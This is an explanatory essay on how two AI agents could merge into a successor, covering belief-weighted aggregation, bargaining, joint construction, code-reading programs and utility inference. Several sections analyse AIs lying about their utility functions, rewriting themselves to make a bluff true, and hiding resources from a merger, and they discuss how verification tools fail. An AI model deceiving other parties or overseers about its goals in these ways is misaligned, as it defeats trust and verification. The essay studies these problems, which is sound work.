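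In a long-lived agent, even a mild disagreement can shift almost all the weight to one side. Suppose Alice thinks a warning light will flash on 60% of days, Bob thinks 50%, and both treat the days as independent. If it flashes on 60 of the first 100 days, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's rises by a factor of 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5. If they started with equal weights and are dividing grain with square-root utilities, her share goes from 50% to 98%. After 1,000 days with 600 flashes, the ratio is more than 500 million to 1. Bob could have agreed to this in advance because he thought so many flashes extremely unlikely, and in return he would gain weight if the light flashed on about half the days.

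To prove the theorem, Critch and Russell imagine that someone secretly tosses a biased coin before the agent starts work. With probability a, the agent is in a world where Alice's beliefs are correct and only her utility counts. With probability b, the same is true of Bob. An ordinary expected utility maximiser that doesn't know how the coin landed would follow exactly the rule above. As it sees more of what Alice predicted, it becomes more confident that it is in her world, and the weight on her utility is equal to this confidence. Critch suggests that a person who reasoned this way might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question by observing the world, even though the coin is fictional and no observation bears on whose goals are right.

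### An agent on a frozen lake

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) describes a small agent that follows this rule. The agent moves around FrozenLake, a standard grid test environment, modified to contain two kinds of goal. One owner wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move works as intended. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice is slippery, so that one move in five fails and the agent lands on the wrong neighbouring square. Desai and colleagues computed the agent's policy in advance and ran it in each owner's version of the world.

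In the world without slips, the agent first headed for goal 2. The first owner assigned each successful move a probability of 1, and the second assigned it 0.8. After eight successful moves, the second owner's weight relative to the first's had fallen to 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of its starting value. At the ninth frame, the agent turned and went to goal 1.

In the slippery world, the first move failed. The first owner had given this a probability of zero, so that owner's weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. No later observation could have restored the weight, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero. An agent that enters a merger completely certain of anything therefore risks losing all its weight after a single observation.

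Desai and colleagues also estimated how the losing owner would judge the agent along the way. From each point on the agent's path, they simulated 100 continuations in the world the loser believed in. The second owner's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned at frame 9, then dropped sharply. The first owner's expected reward collapsed at the first slip. An owner who could still end the arrangement would be tempted to do so at that point.

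The experiment illustrates the theorem but hardly tests whether the method is practical. Reviewers for NIPS (2018), the conference that published the paper, pointed out that the experiment covers a single small environment in which the agent always knows where it is. One reviewer argued that the method isn't reinforcement learning, since the agent plans with models of the world that its owners supply and doesn't learn from rewards. Another doubted that people could state their beliefs precisely enough for the method to work, or would accept a Pareto-optimal result that felt unfair.

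An owner can sometimes gain by lying about their beliefs under this rule, though one reviewer thought it removed the motive to lie because owners gain weight by predicting well. In the cake bet, suppose the starting weights are equal and Alice, who is 90% sure of red, claims to think the colours equally likely. If the cake is red, the ratio of her weight to Bob's is 0.5 to 0.1, and she still gets all of it. If it is green, the ratio is 0.5 to 0.9, which is close enough for the robot to cut the cake. She now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27, and Bob expects 18 instead of 27.

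### Back to the safe

Critch and Russell's rule would make the merger that Dai's AIs refused acceptable to both. The merged agent assesses each combination using the beliefs of the AI that proposed it, so it values each attempt at 2.7 and tries both. If the first AI's combination opens the safe, that AI's weight rises to almost 1, because it gave this event a probability of 0.9 and the other AI gave it almost none. The contents therefore go to the AI that guessed correctly, without the agreement having to specify this.

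So far, the merged agent only matches what the AIs could get separately. But it can also try the combinations one after the other and stop if the first one works. The saved dollar goes to the AI that guessed right, since it now has almost all the weight. The AI whose guess goes first expects 0.9 × (3 + 2) = 4.5, and the other still expects 2.7, because it is almost certain that the first attempt will fail. If they toss a coin for who goes first, each expects 3.6. Both gain from the merger because each risks losing its dollar only in an event that it considers nearly impossible.

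The two AIs can't both be right, though. Someone who averaged their priors would expect this plan to produce 3.6 units in total, less than the 4 units the AIs would get by leaving the safe alone and keeping both dollars. That person might say that the merged agent is wasting money and that the AIs like the plan only because at least one of them is overconfident.

### Agreement that rests on contradictory beliefs

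*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) makes this objection with a story about two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each assigns 1 to killing the other, 0 to calling off the duel and −5 to dying. Each is at least 85% sure of winning, so he expects at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 and prefers to fight. If they both thought the odds were even, each would expect −2 and the duel would not take place. They agree to fight because their opposite beliefs offset their opposite preferences. Gilboa and colleagues see no reason for society to rank the duel above peace just because both men do.

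Mongin calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997). He argues that a preference does not by itself give an outside observer a reason to share it. The observer has to look at people's reasons, which in decisions under uncertainty are their probabilities and utilities. If those reasons conflict, the observer has no common reason to adopt, even when everyone reaches the same conclusion. The argument doesn't assume that anyone is irrational, since each duellist may reason perfectly well from his own beliefs.

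Gilboa and colleagues propose a narrower rule, under which the merged agent must respect unanimous preferences only when everyone agrees on the probabilities involved. If Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities relevant to two options and are both indifferent between them, the merged agent must be indifferent too. They prove that this holds exactly when the merged agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the individual utility functions and its prior is a weighted sum of the individual priors. Guaranteeing that the weights are positive requires further conditions.

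A rule about shared beliefs also determines how to combine conflicting ones. In the first step of the proof, Alice and Bob both give an event a probability of one half, so each is indifferent between betting on it and betting against it. The merged agent must be indifferent too, so it also gives the event a probability of one half. Gilboa and colleagues then show that only a weighted sum of the priors matches Alice and Bob on every such event.

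The impossibility results therefore no longer apply, and Dai's original suggestion of averaging both the utilities and the priors can be used again. The drawback is that the merged agent leaves the safe alone and, if it gives Alice's and Bob's utilities equal weight, cuts every cake in half. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa defended a similar conclusion in 1968. A panel of experts may all prefer one option while their average probabilities and average utilities favour another, and Raiffa thought the averages were the better guide.

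Another drawback of averaging priors is that the result depends on when the agents merge. Suppose a witness who is right 90% of the time reports that the cake is red. If Alice and Bob merge before hearing this, the merged agent moves from 50% to 90%. If they hear it first, Alice moves from 90% to about 99% and Bob from 10% to 50%, so the average is about 74%. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that, under mild conditions, a group can both maximise expected utility and update its beliefs consistently only if it adds its members' utilities and takes a geometric average of their beliefs. For Alice and Bob, this means multiplying their odds on red and taking the square root. Before the report, their odds are 9 and 1/9, which gives merged odds of 1, or 50%. After it, their odds are 81 and 1, which gives 9, or 90%, the same result as merging first.

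Geometric averaging doesn't help with the safe. Suppose there are 1,000 combinations, and each AI gives its favourite a 90% probability and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the other 999. The geometric average then gives each favourite only about 8%, because it sharply lowers the probability of any combination that one of the AIs considers very unlikely.

In *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017) derive an intermediate rule that mixes two scores. The first is the weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, each using that member's own beliefs. The second is an expected utility using a single set of beliefs for the group. If the group's beliefs are the average of the two AIs' priors, an attempt on the safe is worth 2.7 on the first score and 1.35 on the second. The merged agent spends the dollar only if the first score gets more than about 48% of the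 weight.

Critch and Russell's rule is more useful for two agents deciding whether to merge, because each can refuse and will judge the offer by its own beliefs. An AI that expects 2.7 from trying the lock has no reason to accept 2 just because an observer thinks its confidence is misplaced. Gilboa and colleagues don't deny this, since they claim only that the gentlemen's agreement can't justify the duel and leave open whether it should take place. Their argument is stronger when the merged agent serves people who never negotiated its terms. If a government builds an AI for its citizens, few people would want it to neglect those whose forecasts turned out to be wrong.

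The objection also gives the two AIs a reason to talk before they merge, since each knows that the other is 90% sure of a different combination. If neither has better evidence, each might lower its confidence to 45%, and then neither would want to try the lock. Critch and Russell assume that the AIs have already finished this process, so each knows what the other believes and still doesn't want to change its mind. Critch adds that when Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't, she may offer him some of her weight in exchange for the information, but the theorem doesn't determine how much weight she should offer.

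### Updateless agents

Dai later suggested that the theorem might not apply to every kind of agent. We could expect advanced AIs to use a decision procedure that is closed under merging, meaning that two agents that use it merge into another agent that uses it. Dai suspected that updateless decision theory, under which an agent sticks to the policy that looked best from its prior, might already have this property.

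The cake example suggests why this could work. An updateless agent can treat the probability of a world as a measure of how much it cares about that world. Alice then gives her cake a weight of 0.9 if it is red and 0.1 if it is green, and Bob does the reverse. With equal weights for Alice and Bob, the merged agent maximises 0.45 × A + 0.05 × B in the red world and 0.05 × A + 0.45 × B in the green one, where A and B are Alice's and Bob's utilities. These four numbers never change, and the agent maximises both sums by giving a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob. The merged agent also has the same form as the agents that made it, so it could merge again with a third agent.

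The impossibility results don't apply to this agent because it doesn't keep beliefs and utilities separate. How much it values cake for Alice depends on the colour and on what Alice used to believe about the colour, which Hylland and Zeckhauser's first assumption rules out. It still behaves as it would under Critch and Russell's rule. Because it is updateless, it doesn't need to adjust the weights, but whoever predicted badly still loses out, so Bob goes without if the cake is red.

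Dai's suggestion remains a conjecture. Dai gave no proof and admitted to not having thought about it for long. Like Critch's theorem, it also sets aside uncertainty about logic and mathematics. Alice and Bob might disagree about the trillionth digit of π, for example, and want to bet on it, but the model can't represent this disagreement because it assumes that everyone knows everything that follows from their beliefs. Critch points out that the model also assumes a sharp boundary between the machine and its surroundings, which breaks down if other agents can copy or simulate the machine. He expects this gap to be the hardest to fill.

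## Can the agents trust each other's stated utility functions?

The methods described so far combine Alice's and Bob's true utilities and beliefs. In practice, Alice knows only what Bob tells her about his goals and what she can learn by inspecting him. She has to make sure that the successor will do what they agreed and find out what Bob really wanted before the negotiations began. Checking the successor looks feasible, at least in theory, but checking Bob's goals is much harder because he can gain by hiding them.

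### Building the successor together

Joint construction grew out of a proposal by Tim Freeman, another contributor to the SL4 mailing list, for how an AI could prove what code it is running. A copy of the code sent by the AI might be false, so Freeman suggested that the AI let a new machine replace it. Both AIs watch the construction to confirm that the new machine runs the stated code. The old AI then gives the machine all its resources and shuts down.

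Dai pointed out that two AIs could merge in almost the same way:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the successor's code.
2. They build the successor in a place that both can monitor, and each checks that it runs the agreed code.
3. Both transfer their resources to it.
4. Both shut down.

In the third step, either agent could cheat. If Alice transfers her resources first, Bob could keep his and take advantage of her. Dai proposed handling this case in the successor's code. If only Alice transfers, the successor acts exactly as she would have alone, and it carries out the agreement only when both have transferred. Alice then loses nothing by going first. They could also transfer their resources gradually, although some assets, such as legal privileges, can't be divided.

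This protection works only if the successor can tell whether Bob has handed over everything. If he has a secret store of grain, he can collect his share from the merged agent and keep the store too. Joint construction wouldn't reveal the store, because it lets Alice see only what goes into the new machine.

Both agents also need to trust the hardware. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes remote attestation, a feature of some processors. It can prove that a machine has loaded the expected model and that nobody has tampered with the code. The proof is only as trustworthy as the company that designed and made the chip. Alice and Bob could avoid relying on that company by supervising the chip's manufacture themselves, but that is much more work than checking a program.

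### Programs that read each other's code

Alice and Bob might not need to merge if they could read each other's code. The standard test of this idea is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, and neither player gains by switching to another program, but a single extra space in one copy would make both defect.

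*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that search for proofs about each other. One of them, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), looks for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, DUPOC never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

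When DUPOC plays against a copy of itself, each copy cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. They do cooperate if k is large enough, even though this condition looks circular. The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which says that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. DUPOC's code guarantees that "DUPOC cooperates with its copy" is true if it has a short enough proof. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length then shows that such a proof exists, and both copies find it.

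By the same reasoning, two copies of a second program, CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), also defect, although it sounds friendlier. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, which Critch and colleagues had left open. In the paper's proof system, swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns DUPOC into CUPOD and turns any proof into another of the same length. DUPOC therefore finds a proof that CUPOD cooperates exactly when CUPOD finds a proof that DUPOC defects. They can't both succeed, because CUPOD would then defect after DUPOC had proved that it cooperates. So both searches fail, and without a proof, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

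Dai conjectured that agents can reach the same agreements by merging as by reading each other's code. Readers on LessWrong tested this with a simple model of a merger, in which each player names a plan for the successor and a fallback in case the two plans differ. They found that the players can agree on any outcome that gives each at least what it could guarantee for itself. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes essentially the same result for programs that read each other's code.

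In practice, reading code has been difficult. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), programs in a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament received each other's source code, but their analysis was so fragile that the top finishers ignored the code. Language models have made this easier. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote programs that parse an opponent's code and adapt their strategy to it. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* has players write their strategies in prose, which a language model interprets.

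Partial access to another agent's program may not help at all. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if agents can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the other side but acts differently, they can reach only the pure equilibrium outcomes already available without inspection. For example, if Alice can only test Bob's program on 1,000 cases, Bob can submit one that cooperates in those cases and defects in the real one, provided the program can tell them apart. The same danger arises in joint construction if the successor is a neural network that neither agent can read. Partial access did help in Duclaux and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma experiments, where more transparency raised the amount of cooperation that equilibria could sustain.

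Even full access to the code shows only what a program will do. DUPOC and CUPOD contain no payoffs, and their code doesn't show how much their designers wanted to cooperate. If Bob presents a program that rejects any offer below half the grain, Alice can verify that it will do so, but not that Bob himself would have refused a third.

### What Bob gains by lying

In the grain problem, Alice's utility is x, her share of the tonne, and Bob's is √(1 − x). The Nash solution gives Bob a third of the grain, which is worth 0.58 to him. If Bob falsely claims his utility is 1 − x, the merged agent maximises x × (1 − x) and gives him half. His true utility rises to √0.5, or 0.71, while Alice's falls from 0.67 to 0.5.

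The lie works because the Nash solution gives more grain to an agent whose utility gain rises by a larger percentage as its share grows. Bob pretends to value the last kilogram as much as the first, so doubling his share would double his claimed utility, although it raises his true utility by only 41%.

Bob can't improve on this by exaggerating further. Suppose he claims that his utility is (1 − x)², so that each extra kilogram is worth more than the last. If that were true, both agents would do better tossing a coin for the whole tonne than dividing it, so the Nash solution is a fair toss. Bob's true expected utility would then be 0.5, less than if he had told the truth.

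Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, credits the general result to Yakar Kannai and to Crawford and Varian's *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (1979). Suppose everyone knows how the agents rank the outcomes, and each agent can only claim a utility function in which extra grain is worth no more than earlier grain. Under the Nash solution, each agent then does best by claiming to be as willing to take risks as these limits allow, whatever the other agent claims. With a single good, each claims a utility proportional to its share, and they divide the good equally. Alice's utility is x, so her best report happens to be honest.

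Other rules can be easier to exploit. Under range normalisation, Bob gets 0.25 tonnes if the reports are honest. But if he claims that his utility rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first 0.9 tonnes and then stops rising, the merged agent gives him 0.9 tonnes, because up to that point the sum rises by 1.11 per tonne given to Bob and only 1 per tonne given to Alice. The same claim would get him only half a tonne under the Nash solution.

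When there are several goods, Bob can also lie about which ones he prefers. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) treats the choice of what to claim as a game. Kıbrıs explains that no single claim is then best against everything the other agent might say. However, when two agents reach an equilibrium by claiming that each good has a constant value, they often end up with the division a competitive market would produce if each had started with half of everything. In the paperclip and thumbtack example, each AI would get the ore that suits it and make 300 items, so lying leaves neither worse off. This isn't guaranteed, since Kıbrıs warns that in general the outcome after manipulation may not even be Pareto-optimal.

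### Making the lie true

If Alice can read Bob's code, she will find the square root and know he lied, unless he has changed the code first. Ngo pointed out this possibility in 2025. In Ngo's example, an agent demands more cake, claiming that it gets very angry when it doesn't get any. This starts as a bluff, but then the agent modifies itself so that it really does get angry. Freeman's procedure would then appear to prove that the agent had been telling the truth all along.

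Changing his utility function has a drawback for Bob, because the successor will go on serving the new one. Suppose he rewrites himself to value grain in proportion to its weight and gets half a tonne. The successor is later offered a fair coin toss that would replace his half tonne with either nothing or 1.1 tonnes. It accepts, because the average is 0.55 tonnes. By Bob's original standards, the toss is worth 0.5 × √1.1 = 0.52, less than the 0.58 he would have had from an honest merger. Ngo claimed that the benefits of such a lie could outweigh the drawbacks, which is plausible when the successor will face few gambles of this kind.

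Dai accepted that the merger can't rely on what an agent reports, or even on a correct reading of its current utility function. The two sides would have to negotiate a way to find out each other's real goals, perhaps from records of how each AI was trained. Dai added that a superintelligent AI could probably make a good guess at another's original goals from history and simulations, which would make lying much less of a problem.

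Ngo doubted that the agents could trust each other's stated utility functions. A more intelligent AI is better at detecting deception, but an equally intelligent opponent is also better at deceiving. Alice could look at how Bob behaved when he was less capable, but it would be hard to tell whether he had sincerely changed or had learned to hide what he wanted. Ngo also argued that if the agents could discover each other's real goals, they wouldn't need Freeman's mechanism. It is true that they wouldn't need it to prove their goals, but they would still need a way to make each other keep the agreement, which joint construction provides.

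Training records are currently hard to verify. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* states that a developer has no technical way to prove how it trained a model, and could present false or incomplete training data without being detected. Remote attestation doesn't solve this problem, because it shows which model is running, not how it was trained.

Another suggestion in the same discussion was that AIs might develop a way to reveal their internals verifiably, if the other side does the same. Both would choose to give up the ability to deceive in order to get a better deal. The suggestion came with a comparison to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union knowingly left some of each other's spies in place. If a flock of geese set off the radar, a spy could report that no attack was under way.

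Disclosure is also risky because Alice might learn Bob's secrets and then walk away. *Agenda*, a research proposal about trade with partly misaligned AIs, suggests a "negotiation box", a secure environment where a delegate for each side bargains. A related cryptographic tool is secure multi-party computation, which *Auditor in a box* describes as a replacement for a trusted third party. It lets parties who distrust each other compute a result from their private data without revealing the data. Alice and Bob could use it to find the Nash split while keeping their utility functions secret. But if Bob enters a false utility function, the computation will use it to find the split.

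None of these tools detects a change that Bob made before the disclosure. To guard against suspicion of such a change, he could publish a dated cryptographic fingerprint of his code long before he had anyone to bargain with. Alice could then check that the code hadn't changed since. This helps only agents that planned ahead, and Bob may have changed his goals to get a better deal before he published the fingerprint.

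### What do the impossibility theorems rule out?

If Alice can't verify Bob's goals, she might look for a rule that gives him no reason to lie. Two theorems limit what such a rule can achieve.

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite each proved a theorem about rules that pick one outcome, without using chance, from the rankings that agents report. If the rule can pick any of at least three outcomes, and the agents may have any ranking, then either one agent always gets its way or some agent can sometimes gain by lying. So if a merged agent chooses between many possible futures based on its makers' reported goals, and doesn't simply obey one of them, some of those reports may be false.

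The theorem rules out less when Alice already knows something about Bob's preferences. In the grain problem, she knows that he wants as much grain as possible. A rule that always splits the tonne in half gives nobody a reason to lie, favours neither agent, and produces a Pareto-optimal result. The theorem allows this because the agents' possible rankings are so limited.

A rule can also avoid the theorem's limits by using chance. Under random ballot voting, each agent names its favourite outcome, and a randomly drawn ballot decides the result. An agent can only hurt itself by naming a false favourite. But in the grain problem, Alice and Bob would each vote to take all the grain, giving each an expected utility of 0.5. Dividing the grain equally would also give Alice 0.5, but would give Bob 0.71.

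In 1983 Satterthwaite and the economist Roger Myerson proved a theorem about trade. A seller owns one item and a buyer may want it. Each knows only their own value for it, and the two values are independent and come from overlapping ranges. No rule can meet all of these conditions:

- both do best by being honest, if the other is honest;
- the item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more;
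- neither expects to lose by taking part;
- nobody outside pays a subsidy.

Suppose Bob owns a machine, and he and Alice each value it at some amount from $0 to $1,000, with every amount equally likely. They submit sealed bids and trade at the midpoint if Alice's is higher. In the standard equilibrium, if the machine is worth $600 to her and $400 to him, she bids $483 and he asks for $517, so they don't trade and they miss a gain of $200. On average, they get about 84% of the possible gains, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no rule does better in this case without breaking one of the other conditions.

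Alice and Bob could get all the gains with an outside subsidy. Under a scheme named after the economist Theodore Groves, Alice would pay $400, the value Bob reported, and Bob would receive $600, the value Alice reported. Neither person's report affects their own price, so both can safely be honest, but someone else has to provide the $200 difference.

A merger has the same problem if the successor is supposed to use the machine for whichever agent values it more, and each agent can refuse to join after learning its own value. The agents could avoid the loss by signing before either knows what the machine is worth to it. This could work for resources whose uses they have yet to discover, but it doesn't help with goals they already have. Dai's proposal to infer goals from history would instead weaken the assumption that each agent's value is private. Alice and Bob should expect to lose something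 if they can't check each other's claims, though neither theorem shows that mergers are impossible.

### Merging into a procedure

If the agents can't guarantee each other's honesty, Ngo would replace the weighted sum with a decision procedure under which each agent does best by following it honestly. He calls the result a coalitional agent. He also sees an advantage in using a procedure because Alice and Bob can't foresee every situation their successor will face, and a procedure can handle problems they never discussed.

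His best-known example is "I cut, you choose". Suppose the paperclip AI divides the two ores from the earlier example into two piles and the thumbtack AI picks one. The first ore is better for paperclips and the second for thumbtacks. If the paperclip AI knows nothing about the other's needs, its only safe choice is to make two piles that are equally useful to itself, such as half of each ore. Each AI then makes 200 items, whereas an honest merger would make 300 paperclips and 300 thumbtacks.

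If the paperclip AI knows what the other wants, it can do better. It puts slightly more than 67 tonnes of the second ore in one pile, enough for just over 200 thumbtacks, and the rest of the ore in the other. The thumbtack AI takes the first pile, the paperclip AI makes about 333 paperclips, and no ore goes to waste. But the thumbtack AI now has a reason to lie before the cut. If it says both ores are equally useful to it, the paperclip AI will put all the first ore in one pile and the second, with a tiny bonus, in the other. The thumbtack AI then takes the second pile and makes 300 thumbtacks instead of 200. So cutting and choosing removes the motive to lie only if the agents don't discuss their preferences first.

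Ngo also suggested voting between two options, choosing an agent at random for each decision, or making each agent responsible for one kind of decision. These methods lose efficiency because they ignore how much each agent cares. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about two decisions. Winning the first is worth 10 to Alice and 1 to Bob, and winning the second is worth 1 to Alice and 10 to Bob. If they toss a coin each time, each expects 5.5. If Alice makes the first decision and Bob the second, each gets 10, but if the stakes later swap, the same division gives them only 1 each.

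For more complex agents, Ngo proposed combining three methods. The agent's parts would trade in a prediction market to settle what to believe, bid in auctions for the right to carry out plans, and vote on what to value. He hopes that bargaining agents would converge on something like this, but he hasn't proved it. He also admits that such procedures are hard to design and reason about, partly because they may have no goal that anyone could state.

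One reader objected that requiring honesty adds nothing, because of a standard result called the revelation principle. For any rule that people manipulate, there is an honest rule that produces the same outcome by building in the lies they would have told. In the grain problem, the honest version of the Nash solution treats everyone as valuing grain in proportion to its weight and always divides it in half. So an honest procedure doesn't recover the gains lost to lying, but it can save the agents the effort of working out how to lie and guarding against each other's lies.

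People may not be honest even when honesty is in their interest. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* reports that decision makers kept shading their bids when telling the truth was strictly better for them. AIs might calculate their interests more accurately, but Alice would need to know that Bob understood the procedure as well as she did.

Procedures also bring back the problem of reneging, because Alice and Bob keep their own resources and decisions. If Bob keeps losing votes, he may leave. Alice and Bob could prevent this by using joint construction to build the procedure itself. Each could put a copy of themselves inside the successor, hand over everything they own and have the successor run the procedure with the copies. Neither could then withdraw, and nobody would have to write down a utility function for either of them. They would still lose whatever the procedure wastes,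 so a weighted sum is better for agents that can verify each other's goals.

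## Does an agent's behaviour reveal the utility function to be merged?

A weighted sum requires a utility function from each agent, which even an honest agent may be unable to supply. When Dai returned to mergers in 2019, a LessWrong reader objected to the assumption that AIs will have explicit utility functions. An AI may act as if it maximises utility, but its goals may be encoded in a neural network in a form that is hard to write down.

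Dai replied that nobody would need to write the utility functions down. Two AIs could isolate the parts of their networks that encode their utility functions, and their successor could maximise a weighted average of the two outputs. They would probably still have to look inside those parts to set the weights. If an AI's goals were too entangled with the rest of its network to separate, Dai expected AIs with separable goals to outcompete it, because they would be nearly as intelligent and able to merge.

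This assumes that separable goals disadvantage an AI only slightly and that merging benefits it a lot, and Dai gave no evidence for either. The first AI with separable goals would also have no others like it to merge with, so competition would favour its design only once such AIs were already common.

The objection came up again in 2023, when a critic said that if AIs lack explicit utility functions, the claim that they could merge is not much better than the claim that humans could. Dai answered that an AI that keeps improving itself will probably end up with an explicit and stable record of its values, because this protects it from drift and manipulation and makes coordination easier. Even without such a record, Dai said, AIs could negotiate and build successors with compromise values with much less effort than humans, whose nearest equivalent may be raising children together. Dai thought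 that AIs with simple values, such as making paperclips, would find both easier. But an AI must find out what its values are before it can write them down, and if it gets them wrong, it will then protect the wrong values from change.

A researcher at the AI company Conjecture argued that advanced AIs will have learnt utility functions. A planner would imagine possible futures, and a separate network, trained on examples of situations and their scores, would score them. The researcher doubted that programmers could write such a function by hand, even for paperclips. If the function scores what the AI's cameras show, paperclips out of view don't count. If it scores the AI's internal model of the world, the programmers must know in advance how that model will represent a paperclip, and the function stops working when the model changes, as in de Blanc's problem.

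A learnt utility function of this kind would suit Dai's proposal, since it outputs a number that a merged agent could weight and add to the other agent's. However, it is reliable only for situations similar to its training examples. The planner searches for the highest score, so it tends to find plans that the network scores too highly, and a merged agent would be exposed to the errors of two such networks.

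### Would an AI need a utility function to avoid exploitation?

People often argue that capable AIs will maximise expected utility however their makers design them, because violating the axioms would expose them to money pumps like the one that threatened Garrabrant's couple, and capable AIs will avoid those. The philosopher Adam Bales rejected every step of this argument.

Nobody has found a money pump for agents that violate continuity. For example, an AI that puts fire safety before paperclips will pay a penny to avoid any chance of a fire, however small. The AI gets a lower chance of fire for its penny, so it has not taken a guaranteed loss, though the trade may look foolish.

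Bales also doubted that AIs would find it worthwhile to make themselves immune to exploitation. A money pump is a danger only if somebody knows the flaw in the AI's preferences and can offer the right trades. Anyone who wants to exploit an AI could instead use fraud, threats or better information, which work just as well against an agent that obeys every axiom. Company boards vote by majority, which can give them circular preferences, yet they survive in competitive markets. Calculating expected utilities in full detail also takes an impractical amount of computing.

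Self-improvement doesn't necessarily remove the flaws either. Suppose an AI prefers apples to bananas, bananas to carrots and carrots to apples. It could build a successor with consistent preferences that prefers apples to carrots. But that successor would pay to exchange a carrot for an apple, which the original AI would regard as paying to be worse off.

Bales pointed out that any behaviour fits some utility function. An AI that pays a penny for each swap from apple to banana to carrot and back to apple may want a banana at one o'clock and a carrot at two. More simply, we can assign a utility of 1 to whatever the AI does and 0 to everything else.

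Bales concluded that the pressure to avoid exploitation will push AIs towards maximising expected utility mainly in situations they meet often and where somebody is likely to exploit them. Even the original argument would not be enough for a merger, because an AI that behaves as if it had a utility function might not contain one. Someone would then have to infer the function from the AI's behaviour.

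### Two utility functions behind one policy

Suppose Alice and Bob can choose between three options, x, y and z. We have watched Alice many times, and she always picks x. Her choices fit utilities of 1 for x, 0.9 for y and 0 for z, but they fit 1, 0.1 and 0 equally well. Bob's utilities are 0, 0.5 and 1, so y is a possible compromise.

The table adds Bob's utilities to several versions of Alice's, with equal weights. In every row, Alice would pick x if she were choosing alone.

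| Alice's utilities for x, y and z | Sum for x | Sum for y | Sum for z | Merged agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9, 0 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 | y |
| 6, 5.9, 5 (the first row plus 5) | 6 | 6.4 | 6 | y |
| 10, 9, 0 (the first row times 10) | 10 | 9.5 | 1 | x |
| 1, 0.1, 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | x or z |

Adding a constant to Alice's utility function changes nothing, and multiplying it by ten changes only her weight in the merged function. She and Bob would have to settle that weight by normalising or bargaining even if they could read each other's utility functions.

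Normalising doesn't determine the middle value. In the first row, the merged agent picks y whenever Alice's share of the weight is between about 0.36 and 0.83. In the last row, where y is worth only 0.1 to Alice, no weights make it pick y. She and Bob would both prefer to y a lottery with a 40% chance of x and a 60% chance of z, which is worth 0.4 to her and 0.6 to him. Alice's policy is the same in both rows, so her behaviour doesn't reveal whether y is a good compromise.

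### Rewards that cancel out

Most AIs act over many steps. Researchers usually describe such an agent's goal with a reward function, which scores each step. The agent tries to make the total score as high as possible, though it may count later rewards for less, which is called discounting. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function that would explain an agent's actions. The inferred function need not match the one the agent's developers used in training.

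Working backwards from an agent's behaviour never gives a unique utility function, but some of the ambiguity is harmless. Suppose Alice's robot earns 10 for delivering grain from a farm to a barn, and it can go by a bridge or a ford. Suppose it also earns 4 for reaching the bridge and loses 4 on leaving it, and earns 7 for reaching the ford and loses 7 on leaving it. The total is still 10 by the bridge (4 − 4 + 10) and by the ford (7 − 7 + 10), so the robot has no new reason to prefer either route.

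Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described all changes of this kind, which researchers now call potential-based shaping. We assign a number Φ(s), the potential, to each situation s. When the agent moves from s to s′, we add

γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward, where γ is the discount factor, the number by which the agent multiplies rewards for each step of delay. Each situation's potential comes in when the agent arrives and goes out when it leaves, so the total doesn't depend on the route. Ng and colleagues proved that, unless we know more about the environment, this and multiplication by a positive number are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

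Shaping is also harmless in a merger if Alice and Bob act in the same environment and use the same discount factor. Let Φ and Ψ be the potentials hidden in Alice's and Bob's reward functions, and let a and b be the weights on those functions. The weighted sum then contains shaping terms from the single potential a × Φ + b × Ψ, which cancel as before. Adding a constant to every step's reward is harmless too if the agent can't make the task longer or shorter, since otherwise it could collect the constant more often.

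### What an agent's mistakes reveal

How much ambiguity remains depends on how well the agent chooses. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) calculated this ambiguity for several kinds of data, assuming that the observer has an unlimited amount. If the agent always acts optimally, its policy fits every reward function under which the same actions are best, so it doesn't determine Alice's middle value, for example.

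*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, unless the environment has only one situation and two actions, there are always two reward functions that share the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently. A merged agent needs the whole ranking because a compromise policy is usually not optimal for any of the original agents.

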